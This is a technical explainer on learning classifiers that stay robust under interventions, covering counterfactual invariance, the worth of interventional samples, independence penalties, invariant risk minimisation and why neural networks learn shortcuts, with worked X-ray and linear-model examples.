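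An alternative condition is easier to check and has two requirements. First, interventions must be able to replace all the intervened children of Y with independent noise at once, without changing the other equations. Second, any child of Y that descends from one of those children must itself be open to intervention. The five-column graph meets the second requirement, but whether it meets the first depends on how much people can change X₄. If nobody can shift X₄ by more than 0.25, the first requirement fails, and the predictor that uses all five columns has the lower error even in the worst case. A drug that only halves the rate of effusions is also too weak to meet the first requirement.

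### An empty stable blanket

Kühne and colleagues give a simple example of what goes wrong without the requirement about descendants. Let Y be a fair coin flip and X₁ an instrument's reading of Y. A switch, X₂, sets the instrument's mode. When X₂ = 0, the reading is always correct, and when X₂ = 1, it is wrong with probability p < 1/2. Interventions act on the switch. They can make it depend on Y in any way, and this dependence can change from one environment to the next.

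The switch is a child of Y that can be intervened on, so it is forbidden, and so is the reading, which depends on the switch. Y also has no parents, so the stable blanket is empty. Its predictor always gives a probability of 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4.

A better classifier is easy to find. If the switch is at 0, believe the reading. If it is at 1, report 1 − p after a positive reading and p after a negative one. In the noisy mode the average squared error is

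(1 − p) × p² + p × (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

and in the clean mode it is zero. With p at 0.1, the error never exceeds 0.09 in any environment. The classifier never treats the position of the switch as evidence about Y, which would be dangerous. It uses the switch only to decide how far to trust the reading. The equation for the reading hasn't changed, so the reading still tracks Y however someone sets the switch.

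Kühne and colleagues prove that, when the target is numerical, every graph that breaks the requirement about descendants allows some model in which the stable blanket is not worst-case optimal. They add that every graph also allows a model in which the stable blanket is optimal, such as one where the parents determine Y completely. So we can't tell from the graph alone whether a particular stable blanket is too cautious.

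This matters a lot for images because the example's graph also describes a chest X-ray, with inflammation as Y, fluid as the switch and the film as the reading. If interventions can affect fluid, and the film is treated as a single variable, the stable blanket excludes the film and a radiologist has no image to use.

### When the input is an image or a text

The way out is to ask which aspects of the input a classifier may use. Veitch and colleagues propose a criterion called counterfactual invariance. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

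f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

For the X-ray, this means the classifier gives the same answer for the same patient with and without fluid. Nobody has both films, so we can't test this criterion directly on ordinary data. But it implies a statistical independence that we can test, and the direction of cause and effect determines which one.

In the first case, the target Y causes the input X. For example, a reviewer gives a film a star rating and then writes text explaining it. Z is the film's genre. If 80% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings, a perfect predictor f will answer "good" twice as often for romantic comedies. Its answers should therefore depend on genre overall, but not among films with the same rating. The condition is that f(X) is independent of Z given Y.

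The condition can be different when the input causes the target, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Let Z be the reviewer's enthusiasm, and suppose that it is correlated with votes because of a common cause: book reviewers are more upbeat, and book buyers click "helpful" more often. An invariant predictor might use the topic of the review, which enthusiasm doesn't affect. Its output is then independent of Z without conditioning on votes. Among reviews with the same number of votes, the two become dependent, because a review that won many votes despite a dull topic is probably a book review, and so probably enthusiastic.

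If selection rather than a common cause links Z to the votes, the condition is again independence given Y, provided that the parts of the text that Z affects have no bearing on the votes. The right condition therefore depends on how the association arose, even for the same kind of data. Imposing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or discard useful information.

Veitch and colleagues tested this by adding penalties to the training of BERT, a language model. They attached a suffix, chosen by a coin toss Z, to common words such as "the", and then selected product reviews so that Z matched the rating only 30% of the time. In this test, the rating causes the text. Swapping the suffixes afterwards changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of cases for the best model trained with the penalty that matched the causal graph, and in 2.8% for the best model trained with the other penalty. In a second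 test, the model predicted a product's category, and Z was the review's sentiment. The mismatched penalty was meant to make the model less sensitive to swapped adjectives, but it made the model more sensitive to them.

Even a predictor that satisfies the right independence condition may not be invariant, because the condition applies to groups of examples, while invariance is defined for each example separately. Suppose the input contains Z and the result of an unrelated fair coin flip, and a predictor answers "yes" exactly when the two differ. Its answers are independent of Z, but changing Z alone flips every answer.

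Invariance brings a form of robustness. Veitch and colleagues consider new populations in which the causal relations and the overall frequency of Y are the same as in training, and only the common cause or the selection behind the association has changed. Under conditions that always hold when the target causes the input, the invariant predictor with the lowest training error is the best invariant predictor in each of these populations. It has the lowest worst-case error of all predictors only under further conditions, including that no value of Z determines Y and that no useful part of the input depends on both Y and Z.

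They show what can happen otherwise with a one-bit input X, which is 1 only when Y and Z are both 1. If Y = 1, setting Z to 0 makes X equal to 0, and setting Z to 1 makes X equal to 1. An invariant predictor has to give the same answer in both cases, and since X has no other values, its answer is a constant. But Y must be 1 whenever X is 1. A predictor that answers 1 when X is 1 and keeps the constant guess when X is 0 is therefore never worse on any example, in any population, and it is better whenever X = 1 occurs.

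The white patch from the chest X-ray is the same example with "or" in place of "and". A classifier that must be invariant to fluid cannot use the patch, even though a clear film rules out inflammation however the presence of fluid is determined. When a coin flip determines it, a classifier that assigns inflammation a probability of 0.46 for films with a patch and zero for clear ones has a squared error of 0.16. The best invariant classifier assigns 0.3 to every film and has an error of 0.21.

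## What interventional samples add to observational ones

With a causal graph we can work out which predictors will still work after an intervention, but a classifier has to learn one of them from examples, and observational examples may not contain enough information to do so. Suppose that B always equals A in the observational data, so that every patient with inflamed lungs has fluid and nobody else does. A classifier that detects inflammation and one that detects fluid then give the same answer on every film. Both fit the data perfectly, and more observational films would not distinguish them, which statisticians call a failure of identification.

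When a coin toss decides who has fluid, the two classifiers disagree on about half of all films, so the chance that ten such films contain no disagreement is 1 in 1,024. A few interventional examples can therefore distinguish between the classifiers, which no number of observational examples can do.

More observational data doesn't help much even when attributes match imperfectly, as they usually do in real data. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a simulated example in which a confounder links a feature to the target, and the sign of the link reverses between training and testing. An ordinary predictor's squared error was about 18 times as high in testing as in training, and that ratio did not shrink as the training set grew. The ratio was 1.06 for a predictor that also adjusted for the confounder.

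### How many interventional examples change the best rule

In the earlier example with two cues, A's own cue is right 80% of the time whoever sets B. B's cue is right 90% of the time in observational data and 50% after a coin toss. If a fraction β of the training examples is interventional, B's cue is right in a fraction

0.9(1 − β) + 0.5β = 0.9 − 0.4β

of them. This falls below 0.8 once β exceeds 1/4. Above that threshold ERM follows A's cue instead. The classifier's accuracy under intervention jumps from 50% to 80% as β passes 1/4, and adding more interventional examples after that changes nothing.

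The jump is so sharp because the classifier outputs only yes or no. If it outputs probabilities instead, B's cue still has some influence. Trained with β at 0.5, the best such classifier gives A's cue a 90% chance of being right when the two cues agree and 63% when they disagree. After an intervention on B, the correct probability is 80% in both cases.

### The weights in a linear model

Sreekumar and Boddeti, in their 2025 paper, work out what ERM learns when all the relations are linear. In the simplest version, which they also simulate, A is a number with mean zero and variance 1. In observational data B := A, and in interventional data B is independent noise, also with variance 1. The input consists of two noisy signals,

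S₁ := A + N₁

S₂ := B + N₂

where each noise term has variance 1. The learner predicts A as aS₁ + bS₂ and chooses the weights a and b that minimise the average squared error over the mixed training set.

Only a few averages matter for this. Each signal has variance 2 in both kinds of data, and the covariance of A with S₁ is always 1. The covariance of A with S₂ is 1 in observational data and 0 in interventional data, and the same holds for the covariance of S₁ with S₂. In the mixture both equal c = 1 − β, the observational share. Setting the derivatives of the error to zero gives two equations:

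2a + cb = 1

ca + 2b = c

Their solution is

a = (2 − c²) / (4 − c²)

b = c / (4 − c²)

To see how such a predictor performs, we can put the weights into the expressions for its error on each kind of data:

observational error = (1 − a − b)² + a² + b²

interventional error = (1 − a)² + a² + 2b²

| Interventional share β | Weight on S₁ | Weight on S₂ | Observational error | Interventional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
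| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.778 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.338 | 0.691 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.396 | 0.538 |
| 0.9 | 0.499 | 0.025 | 0.476 | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

With no interventional data, ERM gives the two signals equal weight, and its error rises from 1/3 on observational data to 7/9 on interventional data. The last row is the robust predictor, which does not use S₂ and has an error of 1/2 on both. ERM reaches it only when β is 1, because if the training set contains any observational examples, S₂ helps a little on average and gets some weight.

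In the general formula, the numerator of that weight is a product of the observational share, the strength of A's effect on B, the strength of B's signal, the variance of A and the variance of N₁, the noise in A's own signal. In this model, the learner uses the shortcut S₂ because A's own signal is noisy. Without that noise, the variance of N₁ would be zero and ERM would give S₂ no weight, even without interventional data.

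A common remedy is resampling, which draws the rarer interventional examples more often so that both kinds count equally. The table's row for β = 0.5 then applies, whatever the true share of interventional data. Starting from 1% interventional data, resampling removes about 86% of the avoidable interventional error but leaves S₂ with a weight of 0.133. The effect of that weight depends on later interventions. If they set B to values with variance 100 instead of 1, the resampled predictor's error rises to 2.30, while the robust predictor's error stays at 0.5.

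### The price of robustness

As in the cue example, the robust predictor does worse than ERM on observational data, with an error of 0.5 against 0.333, and better training can't close this gap. So a fall in observational accuracy as interventional accuracy rises doesn't necessarily mean that training has gone wrong, because the classifier may have stopped using evidence that was only valid in observational data.

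*Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) proposes a method that uses unlabeled inputs from a new environment to select which columns the classifier should use there. The method keeps a non-causal column if the column still seems reliable based on those inputs.

The linear model shows how this could work. The covariance of S₁ and S₂ is 1 in observational data and 0 after an intervention, and we can measure it without knowing A. A system could use weights of 1/3 and 1/3 when the signals are correlated, and 1/2 and 0 when they are not. Its error would be 1/3 in the first situation and 1/2 in the second, the lowest possible in each. But it needs a batch of inputs from the same situation to measure the covariance, so a clinic with a single film from a new patient could not use this method.

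### Why observational samples are still useful

Observational data is usually worth keeping because interventional samples are more expensive to collect. If interventional samples were unlimited, it would be right to discard the observational data, as the last row of the table seems to suggest.

Suppose we fit the weights by least squares to m interventional examples and nothing else. With p signals and normally distributed variables, the average error on new interventional data is

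0.5 × (1 + p / (m − p − 1))

With two signals and 20 interventional examples, the learner's error is 0.56, close to the robust predictor's 0.5. With only five examples it is 1.0, which is worse than the 0.778 of a predictor fitted to unlimited observational data. If the input contains another 98 signals that are pure noise, the learner has 100 weights to estimate and needs more than 281 interventional examples to beat the observational predictor, and an image contains far more than 100 signals.

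Observational data still provide most of what a robust predictor needs. The predictor's weight on S₁ is the covariance of A and S₁ divided by the variance of S₁, and setting B changes neither quantity. Observational samples are therefore as good as interventional ones for estimating that weight, provided that the learner has another basis for dropping S₂. ERM cannot separate the decision to drop S₂ from the estimation of the weight on S₁.

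### Adding the independence that the graph predicts

The causal graph supplies the missing instruction. Since setting B makes it independent of A, the representations of the two attributes should be unrelated in interventional data. Sreekumar and Boddeti turn this into a penalty. In the linear model, the two representations are

F_A = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂

F_B = q₁S₁ + q₂S₂

The learner predicts A from the representation F_A and B from the representation F_B. The derivation uses vectors for these representations, but single numbers are enough to show the idea. The penalty is the square of the covariance between F_A and F_B, measured only on interventional examples. On observational examples, the two representations should be correlated because the attributes are.

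S₁ and S₂ are independent in the interventional data and each has variance 2, so the covariance is

2p₁q₁ + 2p₂q₂

A representation that is always zero makes this zero, but it can't predict anything. If we require each of the two products to be zero, two useful solutions remain. In the robust one, F_A uses only S₁ and F_B uses only S₂. The other swaps the signals, so the learner predicts inflammation from the signal for fluid and fluid from the signal for inflammation.

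The penalty is zero for both, which leaves the prediction error to decide between them. In the robust solution each attribute has a training error of 1/2, for a total of 1. In the swapped solution each has an error of 1 − c²/2, for a total of 2 − c². The difference is

1 − c² = β(2 − β)

When β = 0, B always equals A, so the two solutions have the same error. With any interventional data, the robust solution has the lower error, but the margin is small when such data are scarce (only 0.02 at β = 0.01).

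Sreekumar and Boddeti's Proposition 1 compares the two solutions for other strengths and variances. If w is the strength of the effect of A on B and the signals are as above, the proposition says that the swapped solution has the higher training error when

β ≥ 1 − 1/|w|

and β is also at least as large as the smaller of these two quantities:

Var(A) / (2 Var(set B) + Var(A))

Var(N₁) / (w² Var(A))

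"Set B" here means B as the intervention sets it. When every strength and variance is 1, the first condition imposes no constraint and the second requires β to be at least 1/3. The direct calculation showed that any β above zero is enough in that case, and Sreekumar and Boddeti acknowledge that the proposition's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. When they drew the parameters at random 5,000 times, the average error of the swapped solution was higher at every β.

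A real threshold can still exist. Suppose A's signal is very noisy (noise variance 9), B's is almost clean (noise variance 0.01), and w is 0.5. The swapped solution then has the lower training error until β reaches about 0.17, because its much better predictions of A outweigh its bad predictions of B.

The proposition also leaves out the case where neither product is zero but the two cancel. For example, F_A = S₁ + S₂ and F_B = S₂ − S₁ are uncorrelated in the interventional data. Sreekumar and Boddeti dismiss such solutions as trivial features that would raise the prediction error. They do raise it when every strength and variance is 1. In that setting, this pair has a total error of 1.47 at β = 0.5, compared with 1 for the robust pair.

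But that isn't true in general. Let N₁ have variance 3 and N₂ variance 0.1, with β still at 0.5 and everything else at 1. The pair F_A = S₁ + 0.25S₂ and F_B = S₂ − 0.07S₁ has almost no penalty and a total training error of 0.819, compared with 0.841 for the robust pair. The conditions of Proposition 1 hold here, yet the learner's best solution still uses some of B's signal to predict A. The interventional error in predicting A is 0.755 with this pair, 0.750 with the robust one and 0.902 with ERM. The penalty therefore removes nearly all of ERM's extra error in this example, but it doesn't guarantee a predictor that ignores B completely.

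The example also shows why the learner has to predict B as well as A. Otherwise, F_B could become any combination of signals uncorrelated with F_A, and the penalty would not really constrain F_A. The method therefore needs labels for both attributes.

In their simulation, Sreekumar and Boddeti set every strength and variance to 1 and β to 0.5, generated 50,000 training examples, and repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. They split the interventional error into a part due to A and its noise and a part due to B and its noise. For ERM, the formulas above give 0.502 for the first part and 0.036 for the second. The penalty left the first part about the same and eliminated the second, as the theory predicts. Neural networks need a stronger penalty because uncorrelated representations can still depend on each other nonlinearly.

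### When nobody knows what changed

The independence penalty requires someone to know which attribute was set and in which examples. Often we know only that the data come from different sources. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposes a method for this situation. Its example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in those from another, 90% do. Nobody intervened on the background, but its link with the label varies between the two sources, which is a reason to distrust it. Pooling and shuffling the photographs would hide that variation.

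Their method, invariant risk minimisation or IRM, looks for a representation Φ on which a single final classifier w is the best possible one for every source at once. If Rₑ is the average error in source e, the problem is to

minimise the sum of Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over all sources

subject to w minimising Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) in each source e

Solving this directly is difficult because every constraint contains another optimisation problem. The practical version fixes w as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty to the training error. For each source, the penalty is the squared rate at which the error would change if we scaled all the outputs up or down slightly. If scaling would reduce the error in some source, multiplication by 1 is not the best final classifier there, and the penalty is positive.

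We can apply this to the linear model by treating the observational and interventional examples as two sources. For the prediction aS₁ + bS₂, scaling brings no improvement when

2a² + 2b² + 2ab = a + b (observational)

2a² + 2b² = a (interventional)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b(2a − 1) = 0, so either b = 0 or a = 1/2. If a = 1/2, the second equation also gives b = 0. The only invariant predictors are therefore the one that always predicts zero and the robust one, with weights 1/2 and 0.

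This result holds for any β, and the learner doesn't have to know which source was interventional or what the intervention did. The result also doesn't require a hard intervention. The calculation has the same outcome if B has variance 1 in both sources and its correlation with A is 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. ERM on an equal mixture of those two sources would give S₂ a weight of 0.26.

Another approach is to minimise the error in whichever source currently has the highest error. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this amounts to ERM with some fixed weighting of the sources. In the linear model, it yields the robust predictor, but only by giving the interventional source all the weight, which brings back the difficulty of learning from few samples. In one of Arjovsky and colleagues' examples, the target is noisier in some sources than in others, and no weighting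 yields the invariant predictor.

### How many sources IRM needs

IRM looks better than the independence penalty so far because it gives the same answer while requiring less knowledge. However, it may need many sources when many features are correlated with the target.

Arjovsky and colleagues' own theorem covers linear representations. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r (the number of independent directions it keeps), it asks for at least

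d − r + d/r

sources that differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways. With d at 100 and r at 10, that means 100 sources. They call the theorem pessimistic and report that two sources were often enough in practice. In one set of simulations, with ten causes and ten effects of the target and three training sources, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM under all eight conditions, usually by orders of magnitude.

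Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give a more precise count of the sources needed for classification. In their model, the label shifts the averages of stable features by the same amount in every source, but shifts the averages of environmental features by an amount that depends on the source. Assuming unlimited data from each source, they prove that for linear models, IRM's best solution is the robust one if and only if there are more sources than environmental features.

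A small example shows what goes wrong with fewer sources. Suppose the environmental features in the animal photographs are grass and sunshine, with the same amount of noise in each. For cows their averages are 2 and 1 in the first country and 1 and 2 in the second, and for camels they are the negatives of these. Grass and sunshine each predict the label better in one country than in the other, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. A classifier can use this sum with the same weight in each country, so it meets IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than a classifier that uses only the animal. It will fail in a third country where cows stand on sand in the shade. Training on photographs from a third country would usually have shown that the sum is unreliable, but with ten environmental features it takes eleven countries. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that,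 with too few sources, a classifier that uses only the environmental features can sometimes satisfy the constraint and beat the robust one on the training data.

A hard intervention changes this count. Suppose the second source consists of photographs for which someone assigned every background feature at random, so that each feature's average is zero for both cows and camels. No combination of grass and sunshine that predicts the label in the first country can predict it in the second source, so no such combination is invariant. If the noise is the same in both sources, these two are enough, however many background features there are. Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because its negative half assumes that the averages in different sources are linearly independent, which is impossible when one source's averages are all zero. Much of the value of an intervention is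 that it removes every association with the intervened attribute at once, whereas ordinary variation between sources only changes some of them.

A nonlinear model can also satisfy IRM's penalty almost perfectly and still fail on a new source. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only stable features for inputs resembling the training data, and all features for everything else. When there are many environmental features, nearly all training inputs fall in the first group, so the penalty is close to zero. In a source whose averages are far enough from those seen in training, nearly all inputs fall in the second group, and the classifier behaves like one trained with ERM. If the associations are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong on at least roughly 97.5% of inputs. The proof shows that such a classifier exists and does well on IRM's objective, but not that training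 would find it. Knowing which attribute was set doesn't prevent this failure, since an independence penalty also constrains a network only on inputs like those it was trained on.

### How much each kind of sample is worth

All of these calculations assume that the arrow runs from A to B. If its direction is in doubt, interventional samples can also help determine it. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (Lungu, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much they contribute for two normally distributed variables with a linear relation, using a Bayesian method that assigns probabilities to three graphs: an arrow in either direction, or no arrow.

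If the true graph has an arrow and all the data are observational, the probability assigned to that graph settles at a value that depends on the method's starting assumptions. If some of the samples are interventional, the gap between that probability and 1 shrinks exponentially, roughly as e^(−DN), where N is the total number of samples and D depends on the share that are interventional.

If the experimenter sets the effect, as in the fluid example, the method needs both kinds of data. Interventional samples would show that fluid and inflammation vary independently, which rules out fluid causing inflammation. But they would also vary independently if they were unrelated, and only observational samples can rule that out. D is therefore zero when the samples are all observational or all interventional, and highest somewhere in between.

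If the experimenter sets the cause instead, interventional samples can be enough on their own. For a fixed total number of samples, they are usually more useful than observational ones. Including observational samples helps only if the experimenter sets the cause to a value that is small compared with its natural spread, and the effect is neither very weak nor very strong relative to the noise. In one of Lungu and colleagues' simulations, D was 0.53 when β was 0.9, 0.30 when β was 0.5, and 0.07 when β was 0.1.

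This comparison assumes that both kinds of sample cost the same. If we can afford a fixed number of interventional samples and observational ones are free, the relevant figure is D divided by β, which is 0.59, 0.60 and 0.70, so extra observational data speeds up learning a little in this setting. Lungu and colleagues find some gain in every setting they plot, and a large gain in some.

Their results concern learning a graph and don't translate directly into classifier accuracy, but other recent work on related problems has similar findings. In the simulations in *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026), most methods for recovering a graph got worse when the samples per intervention fell from 10,000 to 1,000, and the results were similar when the observational samples fell from 10,000 to 2,000.

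Interventional samples are most useful where observational data are sparse. *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data* (2026) studies which people to include in a randomised experiment when a company already has historical logs. With a fifth of the logs and 50,000 experimental samples, choosing people to fill gaps in the logs scored 0.649 at ranking people by how much a treatment would affect them, compared with 0.635 for choosing at random. The advantage narrowed when 80% of the logs were available.

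Replacing all the observational data with interventional data can also make a model's estimates worse. In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) trained a neural network to estimate the effect of a treatment on an outcome when a hidden confounder influenced both, and varied the share of interventional data from zero to one. Adding some interventional data sharply improved the estimates, especially when the confounder was strong. But when all the data were interventional, the estimates were worse than with purely observational data.

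The reason is that the treatment in the interventional data was spread evenly between −1 and 1, while the network had to estimate what would happen if everyone's natural dose rose by one unit. The response was nonlinear, so the effect of one more unit depended on the starting dose, and the interventional data contained no information about people's natural doses. A medical classifier could have the same problem. If every interventional film showed little or no fluid, the films would break the association between fluid and inflammation, but the classifier would learn nothing from them about recognising inflammation behind a large effusion.

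## When neural networks learn the shortcut

In the linear model, ERM used B's signal only because A's signal was noisy. Neural networks can learn the shortcut even when the input shows A without noise, so that a classifier could be right every time, whether or not someone intervenes on B. Sreekumar and Boddeti designed two artificial datasets, Windmill and Circles, to find out when this happens.

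### Two artificial datasets

Each Windmill example is a point in the plane with two yes-or-no attributes, A and B. The points form eight blades around a centre, and the blades alternate between A = 0 and A = 1. B determines a point's distance from the centre, which is less than 1 if B = 1 and between 1 and 2 if B = 0. In observational data B := A, so the points with A = 1 all lie in the inner disc and those with A = 0 in the outer ring. In interventional data a coin toss decides B, so every blade runs from the centre to the rim.

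A single circle separates the two values of B. To separate the values of A, a classifier has to follow the edges of all eight blades. A sine wave bends these edges to make the task harder. Sreekumar and Boddeti informally measure difficulty by the lowest degree of polynomial that can describe the boundary. A circle needs degree 2, straight blades would need degree 4, and bent blades need a higher degree.

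In Circles, the points form four round clusters. A determines whether a cluster lies on the left or right, and B determines whether it lies at the top or bottom, so a vertical line is enough to predict A. In a second version, the clusters are close enough to overlap, which makes some errors unavoidable.

### What ordinary training learns

For their 2025 paper, Sreekumar and Boddeti trained a small network with two hidden layers on 39,600 observational and 400 interventional Windmill examples. The network computed separate representations for A and B. It predicted B almost perfectly on both kinds of data. The table shows how well it predicted A.

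| Training method | Observational accuracy | Interventional accuracy | Relative drop | Feature dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.97% | 58.56% | 0.414 | 0.786 |
| ERM with resampling | 93.24% | 68.65% | 0.264 | 0.537 |

A equals 1 in 60% of examples, so a classifier that always answered "1" would have done slightly better under intervention than ERM.

Resampling raised interventional accuracy by ten points and lowered observational accuracy by almost seven. Sreekumar and Boddeti attribute the drop to the removal of information about B. Such a drop was unavoidable in the linear model, but here the blades predict A perfectly in both kinds of data. The network relied less on the shortcut but had not fully learned to use the blades.

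Adding interventional data improved accuracy only slowly. Averaged over five runs, ERM's interventional accuracy was 60% when 1% of the examples were interventional, 63% at 10%, 70% at 30% and 77% at 50%. Even at 50%, the network didn't learn the correct rule, although that rule fits every training example and a rule that uses only the distance from the centre gets a quarter of them wrong. With resampling, accuracy stayed between 70% and 74% at every interventional share.

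### Dependence between representations

The last column of the table gives the interventional feature dependence, the statistical dependence between the two representations on interventional data. Sreekumar and Boddeti measure it with a normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which compares examples in pairs. The score is high if two examples with similar representations of A also tend to have similar representations of B. It is close to zero for independent representations and cannot exceed 1.

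To test whether dependence and loss of accuracy are correlated more generally, they trained many networks with resampling, varying the depth from one to six hidden layers, the width from 20 to 200 units, and the length of training. The Spearman rank correlation between dependence and the relative drop in accuracy was 0.81, and it was 0.75 with a second measure of dependence, which responds to the strongest single link between the representations.

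Every network with a large drop also had strongly dependent representations, but some networks with dependent representations had little or no drop. This is possible because a representation can contain information about B that the final classification layer doesn't use. A high dependence score is therefore a warning sign but not proof that a classifier uses the shortcut. The correlation also doesn't show that reducing the dependence would improve accuracy, since networks that learned the blades well may have done better on both measures.

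### When larger networks help

The 2023 experiments compared networks with two to four layers and 10 to 100 hidden units, and the results depended on the kind of task.

On the easy version of Circles, the shortcut hardly mattered. With observational data alone, a diagonal line separates the clusters by a wider margin than the correct vertical line does, but it would be right for only 75% of interventional examples. A few interventional examples were enough to prevent this error. Sreekumar and Boddeti saw a drop only when the share of interventional data was down to about 1%, and even then it was little more than 0.01. Resampling at that share removed the drop completely.

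On Windmill, the drop grew to about 0.4 as the blades became more bent, and it shrank as the networks became larger. A larger network can represent a more complicated boundary, so it relies less on the simple one.

On the overlapping version of Circles, larger networks instead lost more accuracy than smaller ones when interventional data were scarce. The vertical line makes errors in both observational and interventional data, while a diagonal line still separates the two observational clusters perfectly. A large network may be able to bend its boundary around the few interventional points and keep using B everywhere else. But the relative drops were all between about 0.015 and 0.03, so the evidence for this reversal is much weaker than the evidence that size helps on Windmill.

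### Earlier explanations

Sreekumar and Boddeti compare the Windmill result to simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple rules. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested the strength of this tendency in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They defined a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces the best boundary needs when using only that feature. In one dataset, a single threshold on the first coordinate predicted the label perfectly. Each of the other 49 coordinates also predicted it perfectly, but the two classes alternated in five bands along each one, so the boundary needed four pieces.

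Shuffling the simple coordinate between examples reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 banded coordinates had no effect on their predictions. Yet the same kinds of network learned the banded coordinates to 100% accuracy when the simple one was removed.

In another experiment, the simple coordinate predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the banded coordinates, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Six networks of different sizes again relied only on the simple coordinate and scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. In the example with two cues, the shortcut was the best rule for observational data, but here using the banded coordinates would have raised accuracy by about five points on data like the training data.

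These results come from datasets in which it is obvious what counts as a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra et al., 2023) criticizes the earlier work for lacking a general definition and gives one for networks with a single hidden layer.

However, simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks in which the reliable feature is simple and always predicts the label, while the shortcut works for most but not all of the training examples. They found two reasons why trained networks still use the shortcut.

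They call one of them geometric skew. Training a linear classifier for long enough leads it towards the maximum-margin solution, which separates the examples by a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. On real images, fitting more examples takes larger weights. A classifier can therefore save weight by using the shortcut for the majority and the reliable features mainly to fit the minority. If the shortcut takes the values 1 and −1, and r is the size of the weights needed to fit the minority divided by the size needed to fit everyone, the shortcut's weight is at least

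1 − 2√r

When r is 0.04, the shortcut contributes 0.6 to the output. Reversing the shortcut then changes the output by 1.2, which is more than the margin of 1, so examples near the boundary change class.

The other reason, statistical skew, comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. Suppose both features take the values 1 and −1, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction p of examples. The first step changes the shortcut's weight by 2p − 1 for every unit it adds to the reliable feature's weight, or 0.82 if the shortcut agrees with the label ten times as often as it disagrees. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative weight, but this may happen only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it would require squaring the training time.

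To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change which weights are needed to fit the data, so there was still no geometric skew. Even so, networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut.

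Resampling corrects statistical skew by reversing that duplication, but it doesn't correct geometric skew, because drawing the same 400 interventional examples more often gives the network no new examples to fit. This may partly explain why resampling improved the Windmill network only to 69%.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace shortcut learning to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a classifier becomes more confident in answers that are already correct. Their network used the shortcut to classify the majority of examples, where the shortcut predicts the label correctly, and memorised the rest. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so it did not rely on the shortcut because training stopped too early. They proposed losses that favour the same margin for every example. If the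 reliable feature has weight a and the shortcut has weight b, the margin is a + b for the majority and a − b for the minority, so the margins are equal only when b is zero and the classifier ignores the shortcut.

### Changing the learner instead of the data

If these failures come partly from the learner, changing the learner might make interventional data unnecessary. Data in which B always equals A still can't identify the target, but a new training method can make better use of a few examples in which A and B differ, or add an assumption about which features are reliable.

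The simplest change is to raise the learning rate, which sets the step size in gradient descent. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at different learning rates and tested them on images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour matched the digit in 97.5% of the training images. The accuracy of ResNet18, a standard image network, ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% and was generally better at higher learning rates. In another test, the label was the left of two digits and the shortcut was the brighter right one. A larger network's accuracy on this task ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%. But on pictures that combined a digit with a photograph, the accuracy of a plain fully connected network stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%.

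Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to overconfidence. Networks learn the shortcut early, and large steps quickly make their outputs more extreme. Suppose a two-class network follows the shortcut and scores its chosen class higher than the other by k. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵏ) when the answer is right and ln(1 + eᵏ) when it is wrong. If 2.5% of the examples contradict the shortcut, they account for 10% of the total loss when k is 1 and 95% when k is 5. The confident mistakes then dominate the training, much as if the data had been resampled to include more of the exceptions.

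Puli and colleagues had suggested instead that large steps keep the average losses of the majority and minority closer together. Barsbey and colleagues measured these losses on two datasets and found them closer with small steps. Under Barsbey and colleagues' explanation, the method depends on the 2.5% of training images in which colour doesn't match the digit. Without those exceptions, there would have been no mistakes to amplify.

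Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, change what the network learns. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like and chooses the class under which the new input is most probable. For images, they add noise to the picture, use a diffusion model to predict that noise once for each class, and choose the class with the smallest prediction error. For text, they place a marker for each class in turn before the passage and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the words.

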